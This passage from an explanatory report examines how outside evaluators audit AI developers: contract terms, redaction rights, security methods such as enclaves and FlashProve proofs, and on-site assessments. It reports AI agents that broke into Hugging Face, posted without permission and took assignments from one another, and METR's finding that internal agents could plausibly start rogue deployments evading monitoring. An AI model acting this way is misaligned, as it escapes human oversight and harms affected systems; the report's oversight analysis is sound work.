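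SecureBio's case weakens Anthropic's argument that approval rights are for newcomers. The nonprofit had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report when the company placed it in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if the company never asks it to change anything.

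OpenAI's November terms are better than those of its summer exercise because Apollo Research and Transluce can tell readers about the restrictions. Still, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but considers Altman's promise unmet.

### Scope and timing

A restrictive scope clause lists the questions, models and dates that the evaluator may examine, so the report can answer only those questions. If the list covered only the monitor's performance on short logs, the evaluator in the example would find no misses and might publish a reassuring result. A permissive clause names a subject, such as the monitoring of internal agents, and lets the evaluator choose the tests.

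Apollo Research's agreement is closer to the restrictive version. Apollo will test four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods. A favourable finding would therefore apply only to those models in those periods, not to everything OpenAI runs.

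Under the same agreement, OpenAI can refuse a request for information within that scope on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because Apollo Research cannot easily prove why OpenAI withheld a document that Apollo has never seen.

METR plans an alignment assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learned by trial and error with rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments within it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted outside experimenters to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

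OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside evaluations help "protect against blind spots". This is a reason for a permissive clause, because the developer's own list of questions is unlikely to cover its blind spots.

If a developer insists on a list, the evaluator can ask for the terms Transluce obtained in its pilot with OpenAI. Transluce may request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Refusals then have a downside for the developer, since readers can draw their own inferences from them.

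The timing clause should set deadlines for the developer as well as the evaluator. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have written the report without that material. A contract can prevent this by starting the evaluation period when the evaluator has the agreed data, or by extending it by a day for each day the data are late.

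The agreement should also set a publication date that moves only for a named reason, such as an unpatched flaw. Without a fixed date, the developer can delay a report indefinitely without ever refusing to approve it, if it can comment, request redactions and then comment on the revised text, with 30 days for each round and no limit on the number of rounds.

### What counts as confidential

The definition of confidential information affects the report more than any other clause, because most of the other restrictions depend on it. A restrictive contract treats everything non-public that the evaluator learns as confidential. If publishing confidential information also requires consent, as in the contract Reuters saw, the developer effectively has a right to approve the report. In the monitoring example, the 30% miss rate is non-public, so the evaluator could report little more than that it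 had "identified areas for improvement".

A permissive contract protects only the categories of information it lists, and none of them covers the evaluator's own conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to this. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can redact only limited areas, which largely match what METR's staff may not see anyway, such as customer data. Under those terms, an evaluator could publish the miss rate. It might also be able to publish the cause, unless the list also protected security details.

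Transluce's contract lets OpenAI request redaction of "intellectual property and other non-public information", which covers far more than intellectual property. It also forbids Transluce from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce will examine at least one such model. Internal models are the hardest for outsiders to check, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal evaluation. If Transluce finds that an internal-only model deceives its overseers more often than the released models do, it can tell OpenAI but cannot publish the result.

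An evaluator who accepts a restriction on publishing findings should at least ask for it to lapse when the developer releases the model. Otherwise the public could be using a model while an accurate assessment of it remained secret.

The agreement needs a separate rule for what staff say in conversation. For example, Apollo Research may publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

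The rule is sensible because an engineer may be wrong or may be repeating office gossip, and an evaluator should look for confirmation anyway. But some facts about an organisation exist only in people's memories. If a manager told an engineer in a corridor to skip a test, there may be no document, and OpenAI could keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it. Asking for an attestation also tells the company what an interviewee said, and if it approved only a few interviewees, it may be able to guess which one.

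A more permissive rule would let the evaluator publish such a statement without naming the employee, label it as unconfirmed, and print the company's reply beside it. Journalists work this way, and readers know how to discount an anonymous source.

### Comment, redaction and approval

Developers should see a draft because they know their systems better than any outside evaluator and may notice that a tester used the wrong settings. In the permissive version of the clause, the developer has a short fixed period to point out errors, and the evaluator decides what to change. METR did this with its *Frontier Risk Report*. It sent the four companies involved a draft one week before publication, explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

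In the restrictive version, the developer can edit the text or insist on wording changes. METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, falls between the two versions. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, but readers still cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

A developer's comments can change the impression a report gives without changing its facts. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They say that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. Emphasis still matters, because many people read only the summary. In the monitoring example, the developer might ask the evaluator to open with the 140 actions the monitor caught and move the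 60 misses to an appendix. Every number would be correct, but a reader who stopped at the opening would be reassured. The contract could let the evaluator publish the developer's comments next to the report, so that the developer can put its case without changing the text.

How much a company can redact from an auditor's report depends on the permitted grounds and on who decides disputes. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore see a conclusion without enough evidence to check it. This makes the report less credible, but other researchers and regulators still learn where to look, which they would not if the report were blocked.

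A confidentiality agreement should say who settles disagreements over redactions. A restrictive contract lets the developer's lawyers decide. Transluce can take a dispute from its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so directors who read it can at least tell whether a requested redaction protects a secret or the company's reputation. But they also oversee the company, so an arbitrator chosen by both sides would be more convincing.

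### The right to disclose redactions

A permissive clause lets the evaluator mark every redaction, describe the kind of information removed, say whether that information supported or weakened the conclusion, and object publicly. METR has nearly all of these rights at Anthropic. According to UA.News, METR can explain the nature of a redaction and say whether it considers the redaction justified, without revealing the content.

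Without such a right, a redacted report can mislead readers more than no report would. Suppose the developer removed the miss rate and the cause, and the evaluator could not disclose the removal. The published text would describe the 200 tests and recommend some improvements to the monitor. Readers would reasonably assume that the evaluator had found nothing serious, because they would not know that anything was missing.

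A disclosure right can also be worded too vaguely. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators may disclose whether it made "major" redactions, and Transluce may say whether restrictions "meaningfully" affected its conclusions. If the contract does not specify who decides what counts as "major" or "meaningful", the two sides may disagree, and the evaluator may have to stay silent until they settle it. It is safer for the contract to leave that decision to the evaluator alone.

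METR decided for itself which redactions to note in the *Frontier Risk Report*. It noted a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that companies also removed some interesting details supporting its key claims, and that these removals are not noted. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of what is important. METR could have avoided this with little effort by marking every removal, however small.

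Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1. Blank entries in a common form such as AEF-1 are easier to notice than omissions in each evaluator's own description. If one report states who could veto publication and the next does not, readers will know to ask about it.

### Who may circulate and describe the report

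Two audits of hiring software from about 2021 show why an agreement should also cover what happens to a finished report.

Pymetrics sold games that employers used to screen job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University audited its software with access to the source code, and secured the right to publish their results. The audit tested whether the software met the company's own claims about fairness, not whether the games identified good employees. Because the paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), is public, critics could examine the methods and object to the narrow scope. Readers could also see that Pymetrics staff were among the co-authors and take that into account.

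HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, the consultancy of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. People who wanted the report had to get it from HireVue and accept restrictions on its use. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had read it, objected that the audit covered one use of the software and did not support such a general claim. The audit had not examined the facial analysis that critics had attacked the company for using.

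Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute because the announcement was public but the report was not freely available. A restrictive contract allows this by letting the developer advertise the result while controlling who sees the report. A permissive contract lets the auditor publish the full report or an agreed summary, requires the developer to link to that publication whenever it mentions the audit, and lets the auditor publicly correct a misleading description.

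METR had to correct a similar misunderstanding in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, where it wrote that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its early work with the developers was all under NDA and consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations, which did not provide meaningful oversight. Evaluators have their own interest in controlling the use of the word "audit", since they share the blame if an "audited" model later does harm.

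### Work for competitors and the length of secrecy

Reuters reported that one measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Its effect depends on whether the ban applies to individual evaluators or to their whole organisation.

If an agreement bars only the people who saw a company's secrets from working with its competitors, an evaluator with enough staff can send different teams to different companies. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company appears to have insisted on a ban for the whole organisation. Such a ban would make comparisons like the *Frontier Risk Report* impossible, since no evaluator could see the internal models of four competitors within two months. Each company would have its own evaluator with its own methods, and readers could not tell whether a better result came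 from a safer model or an easier test. Even a ban on individuals would hurt small evaluators, which may have only one specialist in a subject.

A *cool-off period* extends the restriction beyond the end of the work. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A few months between assignments at rival companies seems reasonable for someone who has read unreleased training code. A period of years would effectively tie evaluators to one developer, and the most experienced might refuse to be embedded at all. OpenAI also reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest. The contract should limit such checks to stated grounds so that the developer cannot use them to exclude a critic.

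The contract also needs to specify how long information stays confidential. A restrictive agreement has no end date, so a redacted passage stays redacted even after the secret has lost its value. A permissive one sets a different period for each kind of information. Customer data and instructions for making weapons should stay confidential permanently. A research method might lose most of its commercial value within a year or two, and the evaluator could then publish the redacted evidence.

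A contract can keep the details of a security flaw confidential until the flaw is fixed. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified the fixes. In a case like this, the contract could let evaluators check the fix and then publish the details. It could also set a final deadline in case the developer never fixes the flaw, and the 90 days proposed for independent researchers would be a reasonable starting point. In the monitoring example, readers would learn the miss rate at once and the cause about three months later.

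### Contact with regulators

A strict NDA forbids the evaluator to show confidential information to anyone, including public authorities, unless a law or court requires disclosure, and even then the evaluator must usually warn the developer first. A permissive NDA lets the evaluator take a serious concern to a regulator on its own initiative, with the unredacted evidence and without notifying the developer. This clause may not affect the published report, but it determines whether anyone with the power to act can see the evidence left out of it.

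Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of OpenAI's own governance. The EU's rules for platforms go further by giving regulators the full audit report. The Illinois law does not clearly entitle officials to the full report, so an auditor working under it has more reason to negotiate a clause that permits contact with them.

American law protects some disclosures whatever the contract says. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, people who reveal a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report or help investigate a suspected violation of law, are not liable under trade secret law. This protection may not cover an evaluator who reports that a monitor misses 30% of unauthorised actions, because that failure may be alarming without being illegal. The evaluator would then have to rely on the contract.

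An agreement should say what an evaluator does on receiving a court order, who pays its legal costs, and that complying with the order does not breach the agreement. According to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawyers in such a case may well demand evaluators' notes and drafts. A developer that fears candid material will end up in court may show evaluators less. This is one argument for limiting voluntary disclosure to serious risks, but it can't justify a contract that keeps those risks from the authorities.

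### Protection from retaliation

Developers can punish an evaluator by suing, by ending the work early or by not inviting it back. A restrictive contract lets the developer leave at any time for any reason, as all four participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* pilot could. If a developer withdraws after a bad result and the evaluator must stay silent, the public sees only the evaluations that went well. A permissive contract lets the developer end the work only for listed breaches, such as a leak, and still lets the evaluator publish what it has already found. At a minimum, the evaluator should be able to say that the work began and that the developer ended it.

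The developer's employees need protection as well, because they often know which documents an auditor should ask for. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. If staff are afraid, evaluators will hear less from them, even if the dismissals were justified.

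Apollo Research's agreement offers only limited reassurance. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo Research may speak to, although Apollo Research can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR's request for private interviews goes further. A contract could support it by listing confidential conversations with evaluators as authorised disclosures, so that employees cannot breach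 company policy by answering honestly.

No clause can oblige a developer to invite an evaluator back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings in the Hugging Face report, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone for this to happen. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". A contract for several assessments over a fixed term would reduce the pressure, because one critical report would not put the next visit at risk, though the pressure would return when the contract came up for renewal.

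## Protecting secrets while auditors work

A contract lets a developer sue over a leak, but suing can't make a secret confidential again once it is on the internet. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Developers and evaluators therefore use practical and technical measures to make leaks less likely. Most of these measures hamper the audit in some way, for example by slowing it down, limiting the auditors' tools or exposing their test questions.

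### What can go wrong

Developers worry most about theft of the weights. A thief could run the model without paying for it and train away its safeguards. A rival can also imitate a model without its weights by training on a large number of its replies, a technique known as *distillation*. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. For this reason, Hurel and colleagues rate even ordinary prompting as a medium risk for model theft. They rate read access to the weights as a high risk.

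Training methods are harder to protect, because an evaluator who learns about them can remember them after leaving. A developer's own staff can also take secrets. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's AI supercomputing centres.

Users' data are at risk when an evaluator studies real conversations, for example to find out how often people ask for help with weapons. The users may never learn of a leak.

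Evaluators also have secrets to protect, including their test questions. Even if the questions stay unpublished, the developer could train its model on them, perhaps by accident if test logs end up in the training data. The seven risk categories of Hurel and colleagues mainly concern protecting the developer and do not include this threat.

Finally, testing can cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to see how dangerous it could become may create a dangerous model. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals to be the riskiest kind of access.

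They based their ratings on expert judgement and published incidents, and describe the ratings as indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the examples did not involve an evaluator. The LLaMA leak did involve outside researchers, but Meta had sent them the weights, and none of the arrangements below requires a developer to do that.

### Accounts and activity logs

Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make every other threat worse. In March 2026, attackers needed only a stolen key to run up a bill at METR's expense. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, accounts that give access only to what the task requires, and credentials that expire automatically.

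These precautions hinder an audit very little, unless an account expires too early. If the developer disputes a finding after the evaluator's access has ended, the evaluator can't repeat the test. It would be better to let access expire some weeks after publication than on the last day of testing.

Activity logs have a more serious drawback, because a complete log contains all the test questions. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review patterns of queries, which can reveal an attempt at distillation, and want both sides to log and review evaluators' sessions. The developer could instead monitor only the number and size of queries, and read the text only if those figures look suspicious. The evaluator can also keep some questions back for a later test. If the model does much better on the old questions than on equally difficult new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

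### Company hardware

A developer can keep documents and code on its own machines and let evaluators use them there. METR's team at Anthropic works on company laptops, for example. The developer can block copying, log which files the evaluators open, and cut off access immediately.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. The embedded assessments of autumn 2026 show that developers can arrange it, at least for a few evaluators.

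Having evaluators work on the developer's hardware protects files, but evaluators will still remember the ideas they read. It also lets the developer watch the investigation. If an evaluator searches for "skipped tests", managers could have an explanation ready by the next day. The evaluator may also have to wait for permission to install their own analysis software.

One solution is to keep the developer's documents on the developer's laptop, and interview notes and drafts on the evaluator's. However, good notes often contain secrets, so the evaluator's laptop also needs strong protection. If evaluators may not take notes away, they have to write the report on a machine that the developer controls.

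### Separation within the evaluator

An evaluator can limit a leak by giving confidential material only to the staff who need it. Typically, a small team sees the evidence, and their colleagues see only text that the developer has cleared. An attacker who breaks into a colleague's account then finds nothing secret. Separation also makes the limits on work for competitors, discussed earlier, easier to accept.

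Hurel and colleagues recommend background checks and security training for the staff involved. They also say that evaluators should have rules for storing transcripts, and that both sides should follow a checklist when someone's access ends. These tasks take up a larger share of a small organisation's time than a large one's, so strict security standards favour large evaluators.

The main drawback of limiting who sees the data is weaker internal review. If METR's best statistician is not on the team with access, they can check whether the report's argument makes sense, but not whether the team calculated a figure correctly. The evaluator can reduce this problem by asking the developer to clear one experienced reviewer, who takes no part in the study, to see the data.

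### Remote interfaces

To test a model's internals, evaluators can use what Tlaie and Farrell call *de facto white-box access*, the ability to run any analysis on a model without copying its parameters. The evaluator sends a program to the developer's servers, where it runs with access to the model and returns only its results. The program could record activations, steer the model by adding a chosen pattern to them, or measure which parts of a prompt influenced a reply.

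Limiting the size of the results slows theft of the model. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If the interface releases at most 100 megabytes a day, copying the whole model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

Many useful tests would fit within that limit. The lie-detection experiment discussed earlier summarised each hidden layer in 256 numbers. At four bytes per number, one layer for 3,000 transcripts takes up about 3 megabytes. But the size limit does not stop every kind of theft. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which Nicholas Carlini and others extracted part of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface.

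The developer will usually want to approve each program before it runs. Approval reveals the evaluator's method and lets the developer refuse an awkward test. It can also make the work very slow, because researchers exploring a model may try dozens of small variations in a day. The two sides could agree in advance on types of analysis that need no further approval, and the developer could refuse only if the results would reveal too much about the weights.

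The same approach can protect users' data. The evaluator asks how many users did something, and the interface returns a number instead of their conversations. *Differential privacy*, which both papers recommend for protecting data, adds random noise so that the answer reveals little about any one person. Formally, including or excluding one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For a simple count of users, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε.

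Differential privacy adds random noise to counts, and with the privacy parameter ε set to 0.1, the typical error is about 14. If 20,000 users asked a chatbot for legal advice, an error of 14 wouldn't matter. If 12 users asked it for help with a biological weapon, the error would be larger than the count. Differential privacy therefore works badly for the rare, serious events that safety evaluators often look for. To study those events, a few cleared staff may have to read the conversations with names and other identifying details removed.

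Auditors using a remote interface still rely on the developer's honesty, because the developer could substitute results just as it could substitute responses in a black-box audit.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. An enclave can protect both sides in an audit:

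1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program and on what it may output.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement containing the program's digital fingerprint. This step is called *attestation*.
3. Both sides check the statement. If the fingerprint matches the agreed program, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test questions.
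4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as a score.

The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. No other measure described so far protects both so well.

Enclaves are poorly suited to exploratory testing, however. If the model gives a strange answer, the evaluator can't read the full exchange unless the agreed output includes it. Each change to the program also produces a new fingerprint and needs new approval. Enclaves are therefore best for a finished test that the evaluator has already tried on another model.

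Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the manufacturer's secret keys and software, and on the chip's resistance to *side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. It also works only on particular graphics chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Song is promoting an alternative, but these are real limits. Still, an evaluator may reasonably trust a chipmaker more than the company under assessment.

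### How a cryptographic proof works

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a reply without relying on a special chip. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer can then attach a proof to each reply, and anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check that the committed weights produced that reply from that prompt. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

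Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Language models do this constantly. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

For n-by-n tables, this takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing C the usual way. If C is wrong and the arithmetic uses a finite set of p numbers, the chance that C passes is at most 1/p. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, uses a number system with p close to 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Real proof systems need more elaborate checks because the checker must not see the tables.

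### FlashProve and its costs

Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source software on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token (a word or part of a word).

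FlashProve is far faster than earlier systems. According to Solberg's *Sable* (2026), zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters and took just under 15 minutes per run. VerInf, another earlier system, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. That is more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf, although the hardware may have differed and FlashProve reaches this speed by processing many requests together.

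Solberg's own system, Sable, can prove longer texts and checks more of each reply, but it does not keep the weights secret.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one graphics card | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Overhead | About 72 to 94 times the time an ordinary system takes to process the same text | 41 to 50 times the time Sable's own engine takes to compute the same tokens |
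| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Secrecy of the weights | Hidden | About 19,000 proofs would reveal them |

The two teams used different models, hardware and baselines, so the overheads are not directly comparable. FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes of preparation, which covers roughly 16 million requests.

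An overhead of 70 times or more is too expensive for every reply on a large commercial service, but an auditor needs only a sample. Suppose a developer secretly sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model. An auditor picks n past replies at random and demands a proof for each. The chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With a sample of 60 replies, the chance of including at least one bad reply is about 95%, and the developer can't produce a valid proof for a bad reply. The auditor must choose the sample after the developer has sent the replies. Otherwise the developer could use the approved model only for the sample.

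### What a proof leaves unproven

FlashProve uses a version of the model that works with whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token, so it does not prove what an ordinary commercial service computes. Commercial systems usually work with rounded decimal numbers, and tiny differences in rounding can change a word. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's first choice at every position.

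Solberg cites an Anthropic measurement in which the whole-number model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the disagreements were independent, the probability that a 100-token reply would match throughout would be 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. To keep honest replies from looking fraudulent, a developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number model to its customers.

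By default, a FlashProve proof also checks only the one token that follows the text in question. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, and Ticong reports that it made no measurable difference to speed. Solberg notes that FlashProve does not check random choices between likely tokens, and that a reply someone has cut short passes as complete. Solberg's system competes with FlashProve, but anyone can test these technical claims on the published code.

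The software could contain errors too. Anthropic's team verified the protocol using Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast checking program gave the same result as the Lean version on every test proof, but the two could still differ on other proofs. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

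Song proposes avoiding the whole-number version by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation, with an allowance for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Reducing that allowance to 10% would multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. Song's preprint reports that one proof took 450 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the method is far from ready for a leading commercial model.

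Even a perfect proof would establish only that a particular model produced a particular reply, not that the model is safe or that the developer trained it as it claims. An evaluator's safety finding applies to the model the public uses only if the evaluator tested weights with the same commitment. FlashProve could be very useful for confirming that the commitments match, but Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its commercial products.

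### Matching the protection to the question

An evaluator testing whether a model can help write working malware needs a version without refusals or filters. They need only its replies, so the weights can stay where they are and a restricted remote account is enough. The account should give access only to that model, work only for named staff with hardware keys, and expire after publication. The developer can monitor the volume of queries without reading them.

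If the evaluator runs the malware to see whether it works, they also need an isolated computer with no route to the internet. They should try to break out of it themselves before giving the model access. An isolated test can't show how the model would use online tools or attack a real network, though a simulated network can make up for some of this.

An evaluator might instead ask whether the model behaves worse when it does not suspect that it is being tested. This requires editing and steering, for which a remote interface with a daily limit on output is enough. The agreement should approve steering in general, so that the evaluator can try many variations without explaining each one. An enclave would hide the test questions better but make this exploratory work much harder. An enclave is worthwhile only if the evaluator suspects the developer of faking results.

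A third evaluator wants to know whether the public gets the model they tested before release. If the concern is an honest mistake, such as releasing the wrong version, they can send the same prompts through ordinary accounts and compare the answers. This needs no special protection, although different filters or hidden instructions could cause a false alarm. A developer that wanted to deceive the evaluator could recognise those prompts and send them to the approved model. The lightest adequate protection against this is to run the public service in enclaves and have their chips attest to the fingerprint of the weights for randomly chosen replies. A system like FlashProve could eventually remove the need to trust the chipmaker, but its 1,024-token limit is too low for many real conversations.

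## Assessing a company from inside

An assessor needs documents and interviews to answer questions about a company itself, and usually has to visit the company to get them. Access to a model, however well protected, only helps answer questions about the model.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had API access to it for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. METR asked, among other things, whether AI had already dramatically sped up Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model. Tasks can show what a model is able to do, but the speed of the research also depends on how much work Anthropic's researchers give the model and how much of the result they throw away. An outsider can't find out either of these by prompting the model.

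### What an assessor gains on site

An assessor inside the company can study models that the public never sees. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, so nobody testing ChatGPT could have come across it.

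Internal documents can show where a company's own experts had doubts. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received the unredacted report and a draft review of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. With both, an outsider can check whether the final report addresses the objections staff raised.

Interviews can reveal facts that investigators would not have known to request. During the Hugging Face investigation, one researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training might explain why the agents took assignments from one another. The investigators could not pursue this because the questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover training.

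People on site can also go back and ask about an answer that surprised them. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their last visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for one that had organised much of the group's work. If they had only sent OpenAI one list of written questions, they might have published the mistake.

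### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR carried out the assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published its findings in May. METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

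Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the pilot.

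The evidence also included a three-week exercise inside Anthropic, in which David Rein of METR attacked some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's internal agents. METR reported that the exercise exposed several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had initiated it separately from the pilot, and METR hoped to arrange similar work elsewhere. The vulnerabilities are poor evidence that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than its competitors', because METR had looked harder there.

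METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. 80,000 Hours left out "plausibly" and reported that the models had all three. METR's wording is more accurate because the field has no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to start a rogue deployment.

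METR's executive summary lists no requests that a company refused. The terms were weak, though, because they let any company leave without public notice before it had approved its own material. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

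### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR sent Wijk and Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits to analyse the data.

The seven agreed questions were:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing
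- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resembled ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned fixes would help. OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, its agents began posting on message boards without permission during training in May, and the intrusion into the company's own infrastructure went on after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including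 the root causes, could take weeks or months.

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out problems with the data.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Limit on automated analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 285 | 40 million tokens a minute |
| 5 and 6 August | The same set, with an explanation of how OpenAI had chosen it | 180 million tokens a minute |
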